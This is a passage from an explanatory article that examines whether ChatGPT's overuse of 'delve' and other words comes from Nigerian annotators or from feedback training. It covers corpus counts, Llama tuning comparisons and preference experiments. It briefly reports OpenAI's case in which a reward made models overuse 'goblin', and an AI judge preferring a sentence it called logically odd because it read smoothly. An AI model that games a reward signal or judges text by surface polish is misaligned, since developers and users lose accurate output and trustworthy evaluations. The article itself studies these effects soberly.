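Whichever way one counts, the Nigerian rate is four or five times the American one, as Hern's column suggests it would be. But the Nigerian rate rests on about three uses. If Nigerians and Americans used the word equally often, and 14 uses fell at random across the two collections, the much smaller Nigerian collection would contain three or more about 4% of the time. That would be moderately good evidence of a difference if the uses were independent, but they may not be, because one author who likes the word could have written two of the three. Chooi also thinks the counts are too low for strong conclusions.

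The Nigerian and American texts differ in type as well as country. Chooi left speech and television out of the American sample, but the word pairs that are relatively more common in it still include "do you", "i was" and "and then", which are typical of stories and chat. The Nigerian texts have relatively more of "such as" and "should be", which suggest essays and reports, where "delve" is more common. The frequency of "delve" depends a good deal on the type of text. In a collection of mostly news texts and transcriptions, Juzek and Ward found about 4.4 uses per million, nearly three times the probable rate in Chooi's American sample. Chooi looked for Nigerian and American collections with matching subjects but found none.

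### Counts from newspapers

Ugwuanyi used a much larger collection, the News on the Web corpus, which covers online news in many countries from 2010 onwards. From 2018 to 2022, "delve into" appeared between 1.47 and 1.69 times per million words. The rate jumped to 4.68 in 2023 and was 4.38 in 2024. The highest rates were in several Asian countries, including Malaysia, Hong Kong and India, while Nigeria and Ghana ranked lower.

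Ugwuanyi concludes that the evidence doesn't support Hern's claim. That is fair, but the ranking doesn't refute the claim either. Hern compared Nigeria with England and the United States, and "delve" could be much more common in Nigeria than in either of them but less common than in Malaysia. Ugwuanyi doesn't give rates for individual countries. News also differs from the business English Hern had in mind, which none of these counts covers.

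A ranking that includes articles from 2023 and later may also partly reflect where journalists use ChatGPT. People also began to avoid "delve". *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025) reports that the word peaked in the abstracts of a large preprint archive between January and March 2024, and that well-known ChatGPT words began to decline there in April, as publicity about them spread. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) describes earlier research with a similar result, in which use of the less notorious "significant" kept rising. Recent texts therefore reflect local English, the influence of chatbots, and efforts to hide that influence.

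A better test would use the Corpus of Global Web-Based English, which has about 1.9 billion words from 20 countries and predates ChatGPT by about a decade. Its national sections average 95 million words, so a word used three times per million would appear nearly 300 times in a section of that size. Juzek and Ward, Chooi, and Ugwuanyi all used other collections. A comparison using this corpus would still have to separate business sites from blogs.

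If "delve" turns out to be most common in Indian English, supporters of the hypothesis could move it from Nigeria to South Asia, which was better represented in OpenAI's InstructGPT survey. But annotators come from so many countries that almost any word will be unusually common in the English of one of them. To test the hypothesis, researchers would have to choose the country from records of who did the labelling, before anyone looked at the word counts.

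### The size problem

Even if the Nigerian figures are right, they are much too low for imitation to explain how often ChatGPT uses "delve". Juzek and Ward had ChatGPT-3.5 write 9,953 scientific abstracts from short notes, and it used forms of the word 218 times per million words, compared with 1.7 in PubMed abstracts. A model that reproduced Nigerian written English exactly would use it at most about 12 times per million, and more likely seven or eight.

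This is a serious problem for Hern's version, in which the model imitates examples that annotators wrote. InstructGPT's demonstrations contained somewhat under half a million words. If Nigerians had written all of them and used "delve" at the higher of the two rates, the word would have appeared about six times. The version about internet text is no stronger, because Nigerian pages are only a small part of the web and a base model learns to use words roughly as often as they appear in its training text.

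The two sets of texts aren't fully comparable, because Chooi's Nigerian texts were general writing and ChatGPT's were abstracts. "Delve" fits easily into the opening of an abstract, as in "This study delves into". The form "delves" made up 84% of ChatGPT's uses but only about a fifth of those in PubMed, so the model seems to have relied heavily on one formula. Nigerian scientists may have favoured the formula too, which a count of their abstracts from before 2022 could test. But imitation alone could explain ChatGPT's rate only if those scientists used "delve" well over a hundred times as often as PubMed's authors in general.

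A rate of 218 per million words amounts to one "delve" in every 23 abstracts of about 200 words. Kobak and colleagues estimated that at least 10% of PubMed abstracts from 2024 had been through a language model, but Liberman pointed out that only 0.59% contained "delve". These figures are compatible if only one ChatGPT abstract in 23 contains the word, since the rise since 2022 would then fit ChatGPT having written about 13% of abstracts. This estimate is rough, because researchers use different models and edit the output. Because "delve" is rare even at ChatGPT's rate, its absence is almost no evidence about whether ChatGPT wrote a text.

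### How a small preference could grow

The size problem does not rule out Willison's version, in which annotators choose between answers, because feedback training can magnify a slight preference. By the formula given earlier, with InstructGPT's setting for β, annotators who chose the answer containing "delve" about 52 times in 100 could produce the whole 127-fold gap between ChatGPT and PubMed. OpenAI has not published its setting for ChatGPT-3.5, so this calculation shows only that an increase of this size is possible.

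But if a preference of 52 in 100 is enough to explain the models' use of "delve", the case for a regional cause is weaker, because the annotators need not come from a country where the word is common. Americans who find it slightly more polished than "look at" could have the same effect. The word's frequency in Nigeria would then matter only as a hint about what Nigerians like to read, and Graham's critics were mostly describing what they say and write, not what they like to read.

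Annotators may also have had few chances to judge "delve". InstructGPT's annotators ranked roughly 200,000 answers. If these averaged 100 words and used "delve" about as often as people do, the word would have appeared around 40 times. It would be hard to train a reward model to favor one word from so few examples. It would be much easier to train it to favor formal, confident prose, which annotators saw in every batch, and "delve" could have become more common as part of that style. This is an inference from InstructGPT, and the models that wrote ChatGPT's candidate answers may already have been using the word more often.

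In one well-documented case, a reward made models use a word much more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models began putting goblins and gremlins into their metaphors. Mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. When OpenAI investigated a further rise with GPT-5.4, it found that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". If each response contained at most one mention, a Nerdy response was almost 80 times as likely as any other to contain the word.

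OpenAI traced much of this to a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, that reward tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same problem. The habit then spread to answers given without the Nerdy personality, and OpenAI found many goblins in the text it had used for the next round of training by imitation. OpenAI describes a loop in which a model's rewarded answers become its training examples. GPT-5.5 kept the habit even though it never had the Nerdy personality, because its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause.

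The goblins were an unintended result of OpenAI rewarding playfulness, and nobody has suggested that they came from a national variety of English. "Delve" could have come from a reward for sounding knowledgeable, as the goblins did from one for sounding nerdy. OpenAI has not published a comparable investigation of "delve", although it presumably has, or once had, the records to carry one out.

### The words changed with the models

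If "delve" came from a stable group of annotators with stable tastes, later models should have kept it. Juzek and Ward repeated their test with GPT-4o-mini, a model from July 2024, using the same notes. The figures below are uses per million words, and the PubMed column is an average over several decades of abstracts:

| Word | PubMed | ChatGPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| delves | 0.3 | 183 | 23 |
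| delve, all forms | 1.7 | 218 | 42 |
| underscores | 4.9 | 60 | 1,049 |
| underscore, all forms | 16 | 89 | 2,728 |
| intricate | 6.2 | 163 | 316 |
| garnered | 2.7 | 21 | 173 |
| groundbreaking | 1.0 | 39 | 18 |

In GPT-4o-mini's abstracts, "delve" was still about 25 times as common as in PubMed, but "underscore" had overtaken it by a wide margin. Some form of "underscore" appeared more than once for every two abstracts. People who had encountered this model first would probably have asked in which country people say "underscore". Juzek and Ward searched ICE for all three forms of the word, and no variety stood out.

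Remotasks left Nigeria in March 2024, probably too late for the regional-English hypothesis to explain most of the drop. Juzek and Ward saw no noticeable difference between GPT-4o-mini and the larger GPT-4o, which was released that May and would have drawn mostly on labels made before March. The publicity about "delve" in April probably came too late for the same reason. Juzek and Ward suggest that OpenAI may have intervened or that annotators had begun to react against overused words. They also warn that their method may be partly responsible, since they gave GPT-4o-mini notes written by ChatGPT-3.5 and different instructions about its role.

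The words that models favour have kept changing. *Beyond Via* (2026) reports that newer models have stopped using both "delve" and "intricate", although use of "intricate" had still been rising in GPT-4o-mini. Most of the models it tested strongly favoured "furthermore", but GPT-5 nano did not. By October 2026, the complaint was about sentence structure. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) finds that recent GPT and Claude models use antithesis, the pattern "X, not Y", more than GPT-4o does when writing research papers. Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 used it in nearly every paper, though less often than GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-6-sol.

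A reward for formal or emphatic prose would explain the changes in models' word habits with fewer coincidences than a new regional source for each habit, because such a reward favours different words as the underlying model and the training data change. It is conceivable that vendors moved from one country to another as the words changed, given how abruptly Scale AI left three countries. But each move would need its own evidence that the new word was common among the new annotators, and for "underscore" the only count by country is evidence against this.

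Models from different companies also overlap in the verbs they use most. *Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* (2026) lists the 50 verbs that GPT-4o, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini Flash 2.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 each used most, and 17 verbs appear on all four lists. Some overlap is inevitable, because any statistics report needs verbs such as "associate". The companies might also have bought labels from the same vendors, so the overlap alone can't show whether the cause is regional or a shared preference for formal prose.

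Evidence from other languages is harder to explain with a regional theory. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) compared people's continuations of texts with a model's. The English words it found the model overusing include "crucial", "align" and "potential". In several other languages, words for emphasising, for importance and for care or rigour were also among the most overused. Nigerian habits in English could hardly cause this directly. They might cause it indirectly, since a model that learns to stress importance in English may do the same in Polish, but many varieties of English share that habit.

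Spelling shows where someone learned English much more clearly than the use of "delve" does. Schools in Nigeria, Kenya and India mostly teach British spelling, so we might expect annotators from these countries to push assistants towards "colour" and "analyse". In *Generative AI and linguistic diversity in academic writing and publishing*, Ugwuanyi, Mair and colleagues report that when Mair asked assistants for British English, they could not keep up even the spelling for more than a few paragraphs. Mair concludes that the US standard is now the only dominant English in assistants' formal writing. Developers may have told annotators to prefer American spelling, or annotators may have seen only pairs in which both answers already used it. Either would explain the American spelling, but anyone who attributes "delve" to annotators' regional English would still have to explain how they passed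 on an uncommon verb but little else that a reader would recognise as theirs.

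## Experiments on whether annotators prefer the words models overuse

Tom Juzek and Zina Ward of Florida State University ran two studies, from 2024 and 2025, to test what annotators like to read, which word counts can't show. Both studies first compare base models with their tuned versions, because annotators can only be responsible for overuse that appears after the base model is finished.

### Word use before and after tuning

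Outsiders can't examine ChatGPT's base model, so in 2024 Juzek and Ward used Meta's Llama 2, which comes in a base and a tuned version. They gave both versions 10,000 human-written abstracts, followed by ChatGPT-3.5's rewrites of the same abstracts. For each set they calculated per-word entropy, which they treat as a measure of how surprising the text is to the model. They later repeated this with Llama 3 and Llama 3.1:

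| Model | Human abstracts | ChatGPT abstracts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, base | 1.616 | 1.633 | +0.017 |
| Llama 2, tuned | 1.051 | 0.886 | −0.165 |
| Llama 3, base | 1.862 | 1.928 | +0.066 |
| Llama 3, tuned | 1.174 | 1.165 | −0.009 |
| Llama 3.1, base | 1.854 | 1.838 | −0.016 |
| Llama 3.1, tuned | 1.731 | 1.653 | −0.078 |

Tuning lowered every figure, but those for ChatGPT's text fell more. The base and tuned versions share an architecture, so the change must come from the later training. But as Juzek and Ward acknowledge, the comparison can't isolate the effect of vocabulary, because ChatGPT's abstracts differ from human ones in other ways.

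In the second study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) split 9,853 PubMed abstracts from 2020 in half and had two small models, Llama 3.2 Base and its tuned version, Llama 3.2 Instruct, continue the first halves. Each model produced over two million words. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base model's text and 51.4 times in the tuned model's. The verb "underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9 per million, and "firstly" from 2.4 to 119.2.

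The percentages for the rarest words are unreliable, since 0.6 per million is only one or two uses in the whole collection. "Radar" is also among the 20 words that rose most, because a few of the abstracts were about radar and only the tuned model kept using the word. The overall pattern is much more reliable. The tuned model used 814 words significantly more than the base model did, and it used 813 of those significantly more than the human authors had in the real second halves, so tuning did more than bring the model up to human usage.

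The same laboratory has since extended the comparison to other companies' models in *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts* (Juzek, Ming and Hernandez, 2026), which used 42,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT and six model families: Falcon, Gemma, Llama, Mistral, OLMo and Yi. The researchers measured the share of 50-word windows containing each word in human text, base model text and tuned model text. A word's score is the smaller of two gaps, tuned minus human and tuned minus base, less any overuse the base model already showed. If a word appears in 10% of human windows, 12% of base windows and 20% of tuned windows, the smaller gap is 8 points, the base model's overuse is 2 points, and the score is 6 points.

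"Furthermore", "additionally", "highlight", "potential" and "crucial" all scored highly. "Suggest" was also heavily overused, but about as much by the base models as by the tuned ones, so tuning doesn't explain its overuse. The score isn't very informative about "delve", because it measures differences in percentage points, and a rare word can become many times more common while gaining less than one point.

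In *Isolating LLM Lexical Bias*, Ming, Hernandez and Juzek (2026) examined the historical origins of the favoured words. With few exceptions, tuning moved the models' nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs towards words of French or Latin origin, such as "nuanced" and "enhance", and away from Germanic ones. (Llama's overall share of French and Latin words fell, because it used fewer nouns and adverbs.) French and Latin words have sounded more formal in English for centuries, in both London and Lagos. Ming and colleagues cautiously suggest that the models are moving towards a "language of prestige". A general reward for formal prose would produce this shift whichever country the annotators came from.

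### Demonstrations can raise a word too

Comparing a base model with a tuned one doesn't show whether preference labels caused the difference between them. Llama 3.2 Instruct had learned from demonstrations as well as preference labels, and had also been trained in safety and the use of software tools. In 2025 Juzek and Ward argued that feedback training was the most plausible cause, because no other step was known to produce overused words. Ming and colleagues are more careful and say that their score cannot "disentangle instruction tuning from preference optimization".

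Researchers can measure the effect of each training stage when a developer publishes a copy of the model after each one. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 language models to "pick a word", and they answered "serendipity" 46% of the time. Parikh also tested the published stages of OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model. The base model never gave that answer in 199 attempts. The share rose to 14% after training on demonstrations, then fell to 7% after direct preference optimization (DPO) and 2% after reinforcement learning.

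In this case the demonstrations introduced the word, and feedback training made it rarer. The word may not have come from a person. "Serendipity" appears in only 395 of about 2.15 million training examples, but in the examples that train OLMo to use tools, it is the word that an artificial random-word generator returns most often. Parikh doesn't show that those examples caused the habit. Picking one word is also a very different task from writing an abstract, and two smaller models never produced "serendipity" at any stage. Still, the result shows that demonstrations can't be ignored.

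Parikh also found that base models already favoured the answers that tuned models give. Given about six popular answers to a prompt such as "name a tree", each base model ranked the most popular one first in 56% to 68% of categories, against 17% by chance. Training on demonstrations didn't raise that share. These results fit the shared-source explanation.

*Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) found that both training stages contributed to models' use of the Mandarin construction *bushi X, ershi Y* ("not X, but Y"), which Chinese readers complain about much as English readers complain about its English equivalent. Five commercial models used it at 2.5 to 9.2 times the human rate. In all five open model families studied, it became more common after training on demonstrations, and it rose again after DPO in the two families with a published DPO stage. However, most of the open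 models still used it less than people do, so they did not reproduce the commercial models' overuse.

Peng and colleagues also examined two public sets of preference labels. The preferred answers contained the construction more often than the rejected ones, by 14.7% in one set and 26.5% in the other. Nobody outside OpenAI can gather this kind of evidence for "delve". The finding is a correlation, and Peng and colleagues say that only controlled retraining could show which training stage caused the rise. This evidence concerns Mandarin, so annotators' regional English is an unlikely explanation.

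Some claims about feedback training go further than the word studies support. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) calls feedback training "probably the decisive" source of a similar habit in English, but its main cited evidence is Juzek and Ward's 2024 work on single words, and it acknowledges that extending the finding from words to a whole construction is an inference.

### The first test, in India

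If preference labels spread these words, people doing an annotator's job should choose texts that contain them. In 2024 Juzek and Ward recruited 201 people in India through Prolific, a website that supplies research participants, and paid them about $15 an hour. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote two abstracts for each of 30 papers, one with at least three overused words and one with none. Each participant saw five of these pairs, mixed with ten filler pairs with no overused words, and chose one abstract from each pair.

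After removing careless participants, Juzek and Ward had 607 ratings of the relevant pairs. Participants slightly preferred the versions without the overused words, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.174). The result depended on whether the abstract with the overused words had "delve" in its first sentence. In the half of the pairs where it did, participants chose the version without those words about 58% of the time (p = 0.023). In the other half, they chose the abstract with the overused words about 52% of the time, a difference that chance could easily produce.

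Juzek and Ward suspect that the participants had heard that "delve" was a sign of ChatGPT, because young people who take online studies probably follow such discussions. If so, testing new participants can no longer show what annotators thought of the word in 2022.

The abstracts were also clumsy because ChatGPT had to use words from a list whether or not they suited the paper. One abstract about spinal injuries said that its findings "surpass previous knowledge". A participant could reject that sentence because it makes little sense, regardless of their opinion of the word "surpass". Juzek and Ward concluded that forcing words into the text had been a mistake.

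The study was also too small. If people really choose the word-rich version 52.4% of the time, as in the second experiment, a standard test on 607 independent ratings would detect that preference only about one time in five. Detecting it four times in five would take about 3,400 ratings. The Indian result is therefore very weak evidence on whether annotators slightly prefer overused words in general.

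### The second test, mostly in Africa

For the 2025 study, Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people, 90% of them from Africa and 10% from Southeast Asia. The 29 eligible countries included Nigeria, Kenya and the Philippines but not India. Juzek and Ward do not say how many participants were Nigerian, so the result can't be read as a finding about Nigerian English.

This time, Juzek and Ward had Llama 3.2 Instruct write 500 abstracts for each of 50 papers without requiring it to use particular words. They kept the abstracts of 90 to 110 words and scored each one by adding up points for its words. A word's points were its percentage rise in frequency from the base model to the tuned model, divided by 1,000, so one "nuanced" added 8.3 points. They then paired the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring abstracts for each paper and used the 30 pairs with the widest gaps. The high-scoring abstracts averaged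 7.2 points and the low-scoring ones 1.7, with almost no difference in length.

The researchers also removed every abstract containing any of the 21 best-known overused words, to avoid the reaction they had seen in India, so nobody in the experiment judged "delve", "intricate" or "underscore". The result applies to those words only if people's liking for other formal words extends to them.

Juzek and Ward asked 400 people to rate 20 pairs of texts each. They excluded 187 people, mostly for missing an instruction, placed in the middle of a text, to click a particular button. The remaining 213 gave 4,039 ratings and chose the version with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time.

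"Nuanced", the word that had risen most in the tuned model, again went against the trend. Participants seemed, if anything, to dislike it. They chose the word-rich version 54.5% of the time when it didn't contain "nuanced", but only 46.6% of the time when it did. Judging by the averages, about eight of the 30 pairs contained the word. Juzek and Ward noticed the difference only after the experiment and suggest that "nuanced" had begun to stand out, as "delve" had.

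### Whether 52.4% differs from chance

Juzek and Ward call the overall preference highly significant, based on a chi-square test (χ² = 9.4, p < 0.01). The test assumes that the 4,039 ratings are independent, but 213 people gave about 19 ratings each, all on the same 30 pairs. If a few of the abstracts rich in overused words happened to be better written, more than a hundred people would have favoured each of them, and the test would count every one of those choices as separate evidence about vocabulary.

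They therefore also fitted a mixed model, a kind of regression that allows for differences between participants and between pairs. It estimated the preference for the word-rich abstract at 0.524, where 0.5 would mean no preference. The z-value of 33.2 means that the estimate is 33.2 standard errors from zero. Zero would mean that nobody ever chose the word-rich abstract, so this z-value doesn't test whether participants had a preference.

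The comparison with 0.5 is this reference's own calculation from the published figures. Dividing 0.524 by 33.2 gives a standard error of about 0.016. The estimate is 0.024 above 0.5, so z is about 1.5. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 13% of the time, so the difference is not significant by the usual standard. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.493 to 0.555.

Even that standard error may be too small, because the paper also reports a variance of 0.104 between participants. If this variance reflects lasting differences between people, it alone would give a sample of 213 a standard error of at least 0.022, and the evidence would be even weaker.

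These results don't rule out a preference, since the interval includes values that would matter a good deal in training. Participants chose the versions of these abstracts with more of the overused words slightly more often, but the experiment doesn't establish that another group, reading another 30 pairs, would do the same. Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters* said that the testers "did prefer outputs that contained AI buzzwords" without giving the size of the preference, which made the finding sound stronger than it is.

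Participants may also have been responding to something other than the chosen words, because Llama wrote the two versions separately and they differed in other ways. Juzek and Ward looked through the pairs and saw no obvious pattern, but they accept that the abstracts with more of those words might share some other attractive feature. Editing a single word in otherwise identical abstracts would rule this out, although the effect would probably be smaller and need many more ratings to detect.

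### How much a slight preference could be amplified

Juzek and Ward think that slight preferences like this one grow during training, and the formulas given earlier show by how much. A preference of 52.4% corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.524/0.476), or 0.096. The tuned model then multiplies the odds of the word-rich abstract against the plain one by exp(0.096/β), where β is the setting that limits how far training can move the model. The multiplier is 2.6 at β = 0.1 and 6.8 at β = 0.05. The ends of the confidence interval give very different answers:

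| Share choosing the word-rich version | Reward gap | Multiplier at β = 0.1 | Multiplier at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49.3% | −0.028 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| 52.4% | 0.096 | 2.6 | 6.8 |
| 55.5% | 0.221 | 9.1 | 83 |

The experiment is therefore consistent with feedback training making abstracts rich in the overused words anywhere from somewhat rarer to 83 times as common. Training can amplify a slight preference into a large effect, but it amplifies the uncertainty about that preference just as much.

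The calculation assumes that the reward model learns the preference exactly, that training runs until the model matches the formula, and that the annotators who made the real labels share the participants' tastes. The first two are not guaranteed, as Ferrara and colleagues found when a strong preference for formatting barely changed their models' output.

The multiplier also applies to a whole abstract, not to each word in it. If three favoured words contributed equally to the gap of 0.096, each word's multiplier would be only about 1.4 at β = 0.1, or 1.9 at β = 0.05. The observed increases were far larger, about 29 times for "underscore" and 84 times for "nuanced".

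For "nuanced", the formula predicts a decrease, although models overuse the word. A preference of 46.6% corresponds to a negative reward gap, and at β = 0.1 feedback training would cut the likelihood of abstracts containing the word, relative to the plain ones, to about a quarter of what it was. The annotators who made Meta's labels may have liked the word before it became notorious, or the increase may have come from demonstrations or from a reward for a general style that "nuanced" fits. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but it doesn't support the simplest account, in which annotators liked the word and the model learned it from them.

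### Region, age and haste

Even if the 52.4% is a real preference, it may be unrelated to where the participants lived. Neither experiment had a comparison group in the United States or Britain. If Americans reading the same pairs also chose the version with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time, the preference would be one that English readers share in general, and it would not support the regional-English hypothesis.

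Juzek and Ward chose the countries in the belief that companies usually hire these annotators in poorer countries. They cite, among other sources, TIME's investigation of Sama, where the Kenyan annotators were making safety labels. The belief may well be right, but the evidence for it is better in some countries than in others. Juzek and Ward leave the regional explanation open, along with two others.

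Age is one of them, since annotators tend to be young and almost all of the overused words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT existed. The participants in 2025 were 30 on average. Young people often lead changes in a language, so a model trained on their choices might adopt words that were already spreading, but much faster. If so, young annotators in Britain would have much the same effect on a model as young annotators in Kenya. This explanation fits Paul Graham's Nigerian critics less well, because they remembered "delve" from their schooldays and didn't see it as new.

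The other explanation, which Juzek and Ward suggested in 2024, is that rushed annotators may treat particular words as a sign of quality. They thought low pay and time pressure made this more likely. They doubted that annotators ranked many scientific abstracts. They considered it more likely that annotators rewarded academic-sounding prose in general, and that this preference then carried over into the models' scientific writing.

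The experiments were badly suited to testing whether hurried readers rely on impressive words, for good ethical reasons. Participants earned $15 an hour, and the researchers warned those who went too fast. In 2025 they also discarded any rating that took less than 40% of an estimated minimum reading time, which would be roughly 14 seconds for two abstracts of about 700 characters each. If hurried readers do rely on impressive words, these rules removed many of the people most likely to show the effect, and real annotators might have a stronger preference than 52.4%.

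A better experiment would give the same pairs to people in Nigeria, the Philippines, Britain and the United States, matched for age and education, and randomly give some of them much less time. The regional-English hypothesis predicts a difference between countries among people given the same amount of time, while the haste explanation predicts a difference within a country between people given more and less time. The experiment would need about 6,800 independent ratings from each of two countries to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 2.4 percentage points between them, and more if the same people gave repeated ratings.

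### Other readers and other judges

No one appears to have run that experiment, but several recent studies asked people to choose between texts in similar ways. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), raters compared scientific texts with versions a language model had tried to improve. They tended to prefer the model's versions, especially for clarity and excitement. Raters disagreed sharply about which texts seemed trustworthy and authentic, with some clearly favouring the human originals and others the rewrites. A small group of annotators could therefore favour either version by chance, whatever country they came from.

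Training in writing seems to strongly affect which text readers prefer. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared the judgments of 516 college-educated general readers with those of 28 readers trained in writing on Master of Fine Arts courses. When the AI text came from ordinary prompting, the general readers preferred its writing quality in 50% to 62% of trials, depending on the model, while the trained readers preferred the human text with odds of roughly eight to one. The general readers also barely agreed with one another about particular excerpts.

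These were literary excerpts, so the figures don't apply to abstracts or to an assistant's answers. But the gap between the two groups is far larger than the 2.4 points at issue in the 2025 experiment. Developers might have changed their models' style more by choosing annotators for their literary training than by hiring them in any other country.

The closest thing to a regional comparison is *DialectLLM* (2026), which asked native speakers of several varieties of English how an assistant should answer in their own variety. For each variety, they compared 100 pairs of responses, one with strongly local wording, as a user might write, and the other a milder version meant for an assistant. Overall, they preferred the milder version 80.65% of the time and the strongly local one only 4.23%. Nigerian speakers preferred the milder version in about 91% of comparisons, Filipinos in about 88%, and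 speakers of Indian English in only 53%. Each group judged its own set of pairs, so these differences may reflect the texts more than the speakers.

This suggests that annotators don't simply reward the English they speak at home. In their comments, speakers described features of the local versions as natural for a user but out of place in an assistant's answer. That distinction would help explain why assistants show so few obvious signs of Nigerian or Philippine English, even if people from those countries ranked their answers. The finding is much weaker evidence about "delve", because Graham's Nigerian critics regard the word as ordinary formal English and might well expect it from an assistant.

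Some reward models, the software that judges answers, show a similar preference. Peng and colleagues took answers containing "not X, but Y" and reversed the order to "Y, not X", leaving the content almost unchanged. Even where the context didn't call for the contrast, three of the five reward models they tested preferred the original order in 68% to 77% of untied comparisons. A fourth preferred it less strongly, and the fifth preferred the reversed order. The first three models' preferences were much stronger than the 52.4% that Juzek and Ward found in people, though they concern a different feature of style.

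Peng and colleagues also had two assistants, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-sol, compare the original answers with versions that kept only Y. Both favoured the originals on average, Claude more clearly than GPT. Neither favoured them less when nothing in the context had suggested X. One answer said that Lionel Messi's World Cup title was "not because he finally won" but because of the decades he had given for it. The AI judge called the sentence "slightly odd logically" but preferred it anyway because it "reads smoothly and passionately".

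## Comparing Llama models from before and after Nigerian annotators lost access

Chooi, the Harvard researcher who counted "delve" in Nigerian and American texts, looked in Meta's Llama models for traces of real annotators' English, which volunteers' choices between abstracts can't reveal. The study is the most direct test of the regional-English hypothesis so far. It compares Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023, with Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024. Remotasks left Nigeria between the two releases, in March 2024. If Nigerians helped to tune Llama 2 but not Llama 3.1, Nigerian English might show only in Llama 2.

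Chooi chose two models from one company, released a year apart, to limit other differences between them. Chooi left out Llama 3 because it came out in April 2024, so soon after the closure that Nigerians could well have worked on it.

The base and tuned versions of both models answered the same questions from two standard test sets, AlpacaEval and MT-Bench. One asked for famous actors who began their careers on Broadway, and another for a blog post about a trip to Hawaii. Chooi measured how far each model's answers were from the same Nigerian and American texts.

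### Measuring the distance between two collections of text

The measurement uses pairs of neighbouring words, such as "it is" or "of the". For each collection, Chooi calculated what share of all its pairs each pair makes up, and then compared the two sets of shares with a formula called the Jensen–Shannon distance:

D(P, Q) = √(½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M))

P and Q are a word pair's shares in the two collections, M is the average of P and Q, and Σ means adding up over all pairs. Suppose someone picks one of the two collections by tossing a coin, then draws a word pair from it at random. The quantity under the square root is the average amount of information, in bits, that the pair gives about which collection it came from. The distance is 0 if every pair has the same share in both collections, because seeing the pair then doesn't help you guess the collection, and 1 if the collections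 have no pairs in common, because you can then always tell which one it came from.

Suppose the language had only two word pairs, "it is" and "it's a". If one collection used "it is" 60% of the time and the other 40%, the distance between them would be 0.17. If the figures were 80% and 20%, the distance would be 0.53.

Real English has an enormous number of pairs, and most of them are rare. Many appear in only one collection because the texts happen to cover different topics, so the distance between even two similar collections is large. The distance between the Nigerian and American texts is 0.6617, and most of that probably has little to do with nationality.

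### Both tuned models moved away from both collections

These are the distances Chooi reports, with the gap between them in the last column. A larger gap means a model is closer to the Nigerian texts relative to the American ones.

| Model | Distance from Nigerian texts | Distance from US texts | US distance minus Nigerian distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, base | 0.6913 | 0.7062 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 2, tuned | 0.6946 | 0.7128 | 0.0182 |
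| Llama 3.1, base | 0.6915 | 0.7064 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 3.1, tuned | 0.7091 | 0.7224 | 0.0133 |

The gap is the same for both base models. Tuning widened it by 0.0033 in Llama 2 and narrowed it by 0.0016 in Llama 3.1. Chooi uses the change in Llama 3.1 to estimate what tuning would have done to Llama 2 without Nigerian annotators, an approach economists call difference-in-differences. Chooi suggests that Nigerian annotators may account for the 0.0049 difference between the two changes.

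Tuning moved Llama 2 away from both sets of texts, by 0.0033 from the Nigerian ones and 0.0066 from the American ones. Chooi writes that the tuned model "moved toward Nigerian English", which is true only relative to American English. Tuning moved Llama 3.1 much further from both, by 0.0176 from the Nigerian texts and 0.0160 from the American ones.

The two tuned models were also closer to each other (0.6011) than either was to its own base model (0.6486 for Llama 2 and 0.6691 for Llama 3.1). All four models answered the same questions, so shared topics can't explain this. It seems that tuning gave both models much the same assistant style, and that within it they differ only slightly in how Nigerian or American their English is.

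All four models were closer to the Nigerian texts than to the American ones, including the two base models, which had not yet been trained on annotators' work. If the distance mainly measured nationality, the base models would probably be closer to the American texts, since Chooi describes the internet text they learn from as predominantly American. A likelier explanation is the difference in text type that also complicated the "delve" counts, since a model answering test questions writes text more like the Nigerian essays and reports than the American stories and chat.

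Chooi compares changes in distance, so a constant mismatch of this kind would cancel out. It wouldn't if tuning made one model more essay-like than the other, and Chooi's examples suggest that this could have happened. For the Hawaii post, tuned Llama 2 wrote a short introduction under the heading "Introduction" and then a numbered list of cultural experiences. Tuned Llama 3.1 told a story that began, "As I stepped off the plane in Honolulu". One pair of answers can't show how common this difference was. But if it was common, Llama 3.1 would have moved closer to a collection full of stories, and Llama 2 closer to one full of reports, regardless of who labelled their training data. Chooi accepts that differences in text type might explain the result better than differences in national style.

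The base models are also an odd baseline. Asked about Broadway actors, the Llama 3.1 base model described Broadway as a famous street in New York, then repeated the description word for word. Asked for the Hawaii post, the Llama 2 base model wrote advice about what such a post should contain. The change from base to tuned model therefore includes learning to answer the question, which considerably affects the choice of word pairs.

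### Whether the difference could be chance

Chooi gives no confidence intervals, so it is hard to tell whether 0.0049 is more than chance would produce. The two base models' distances from each collection differ by only 0.0002, although Meta trained them on different text, which suggests that the measurement isn't very noisy. But this is a single comparison, and the close match could be luck.

Sample size also matters, because a smaller sample misses more of the rare word pairs and so tends to look further from any collection it is compared with. Tuned Llama 2 produced 13% fewer word pairs than its base model, while the two versions of Llama 3.1 produced almost the same number. This could explain some of Llama 2's apparent movement, but it would increase the model's distance from both collections, so it should have less effect on the difference between those distances.

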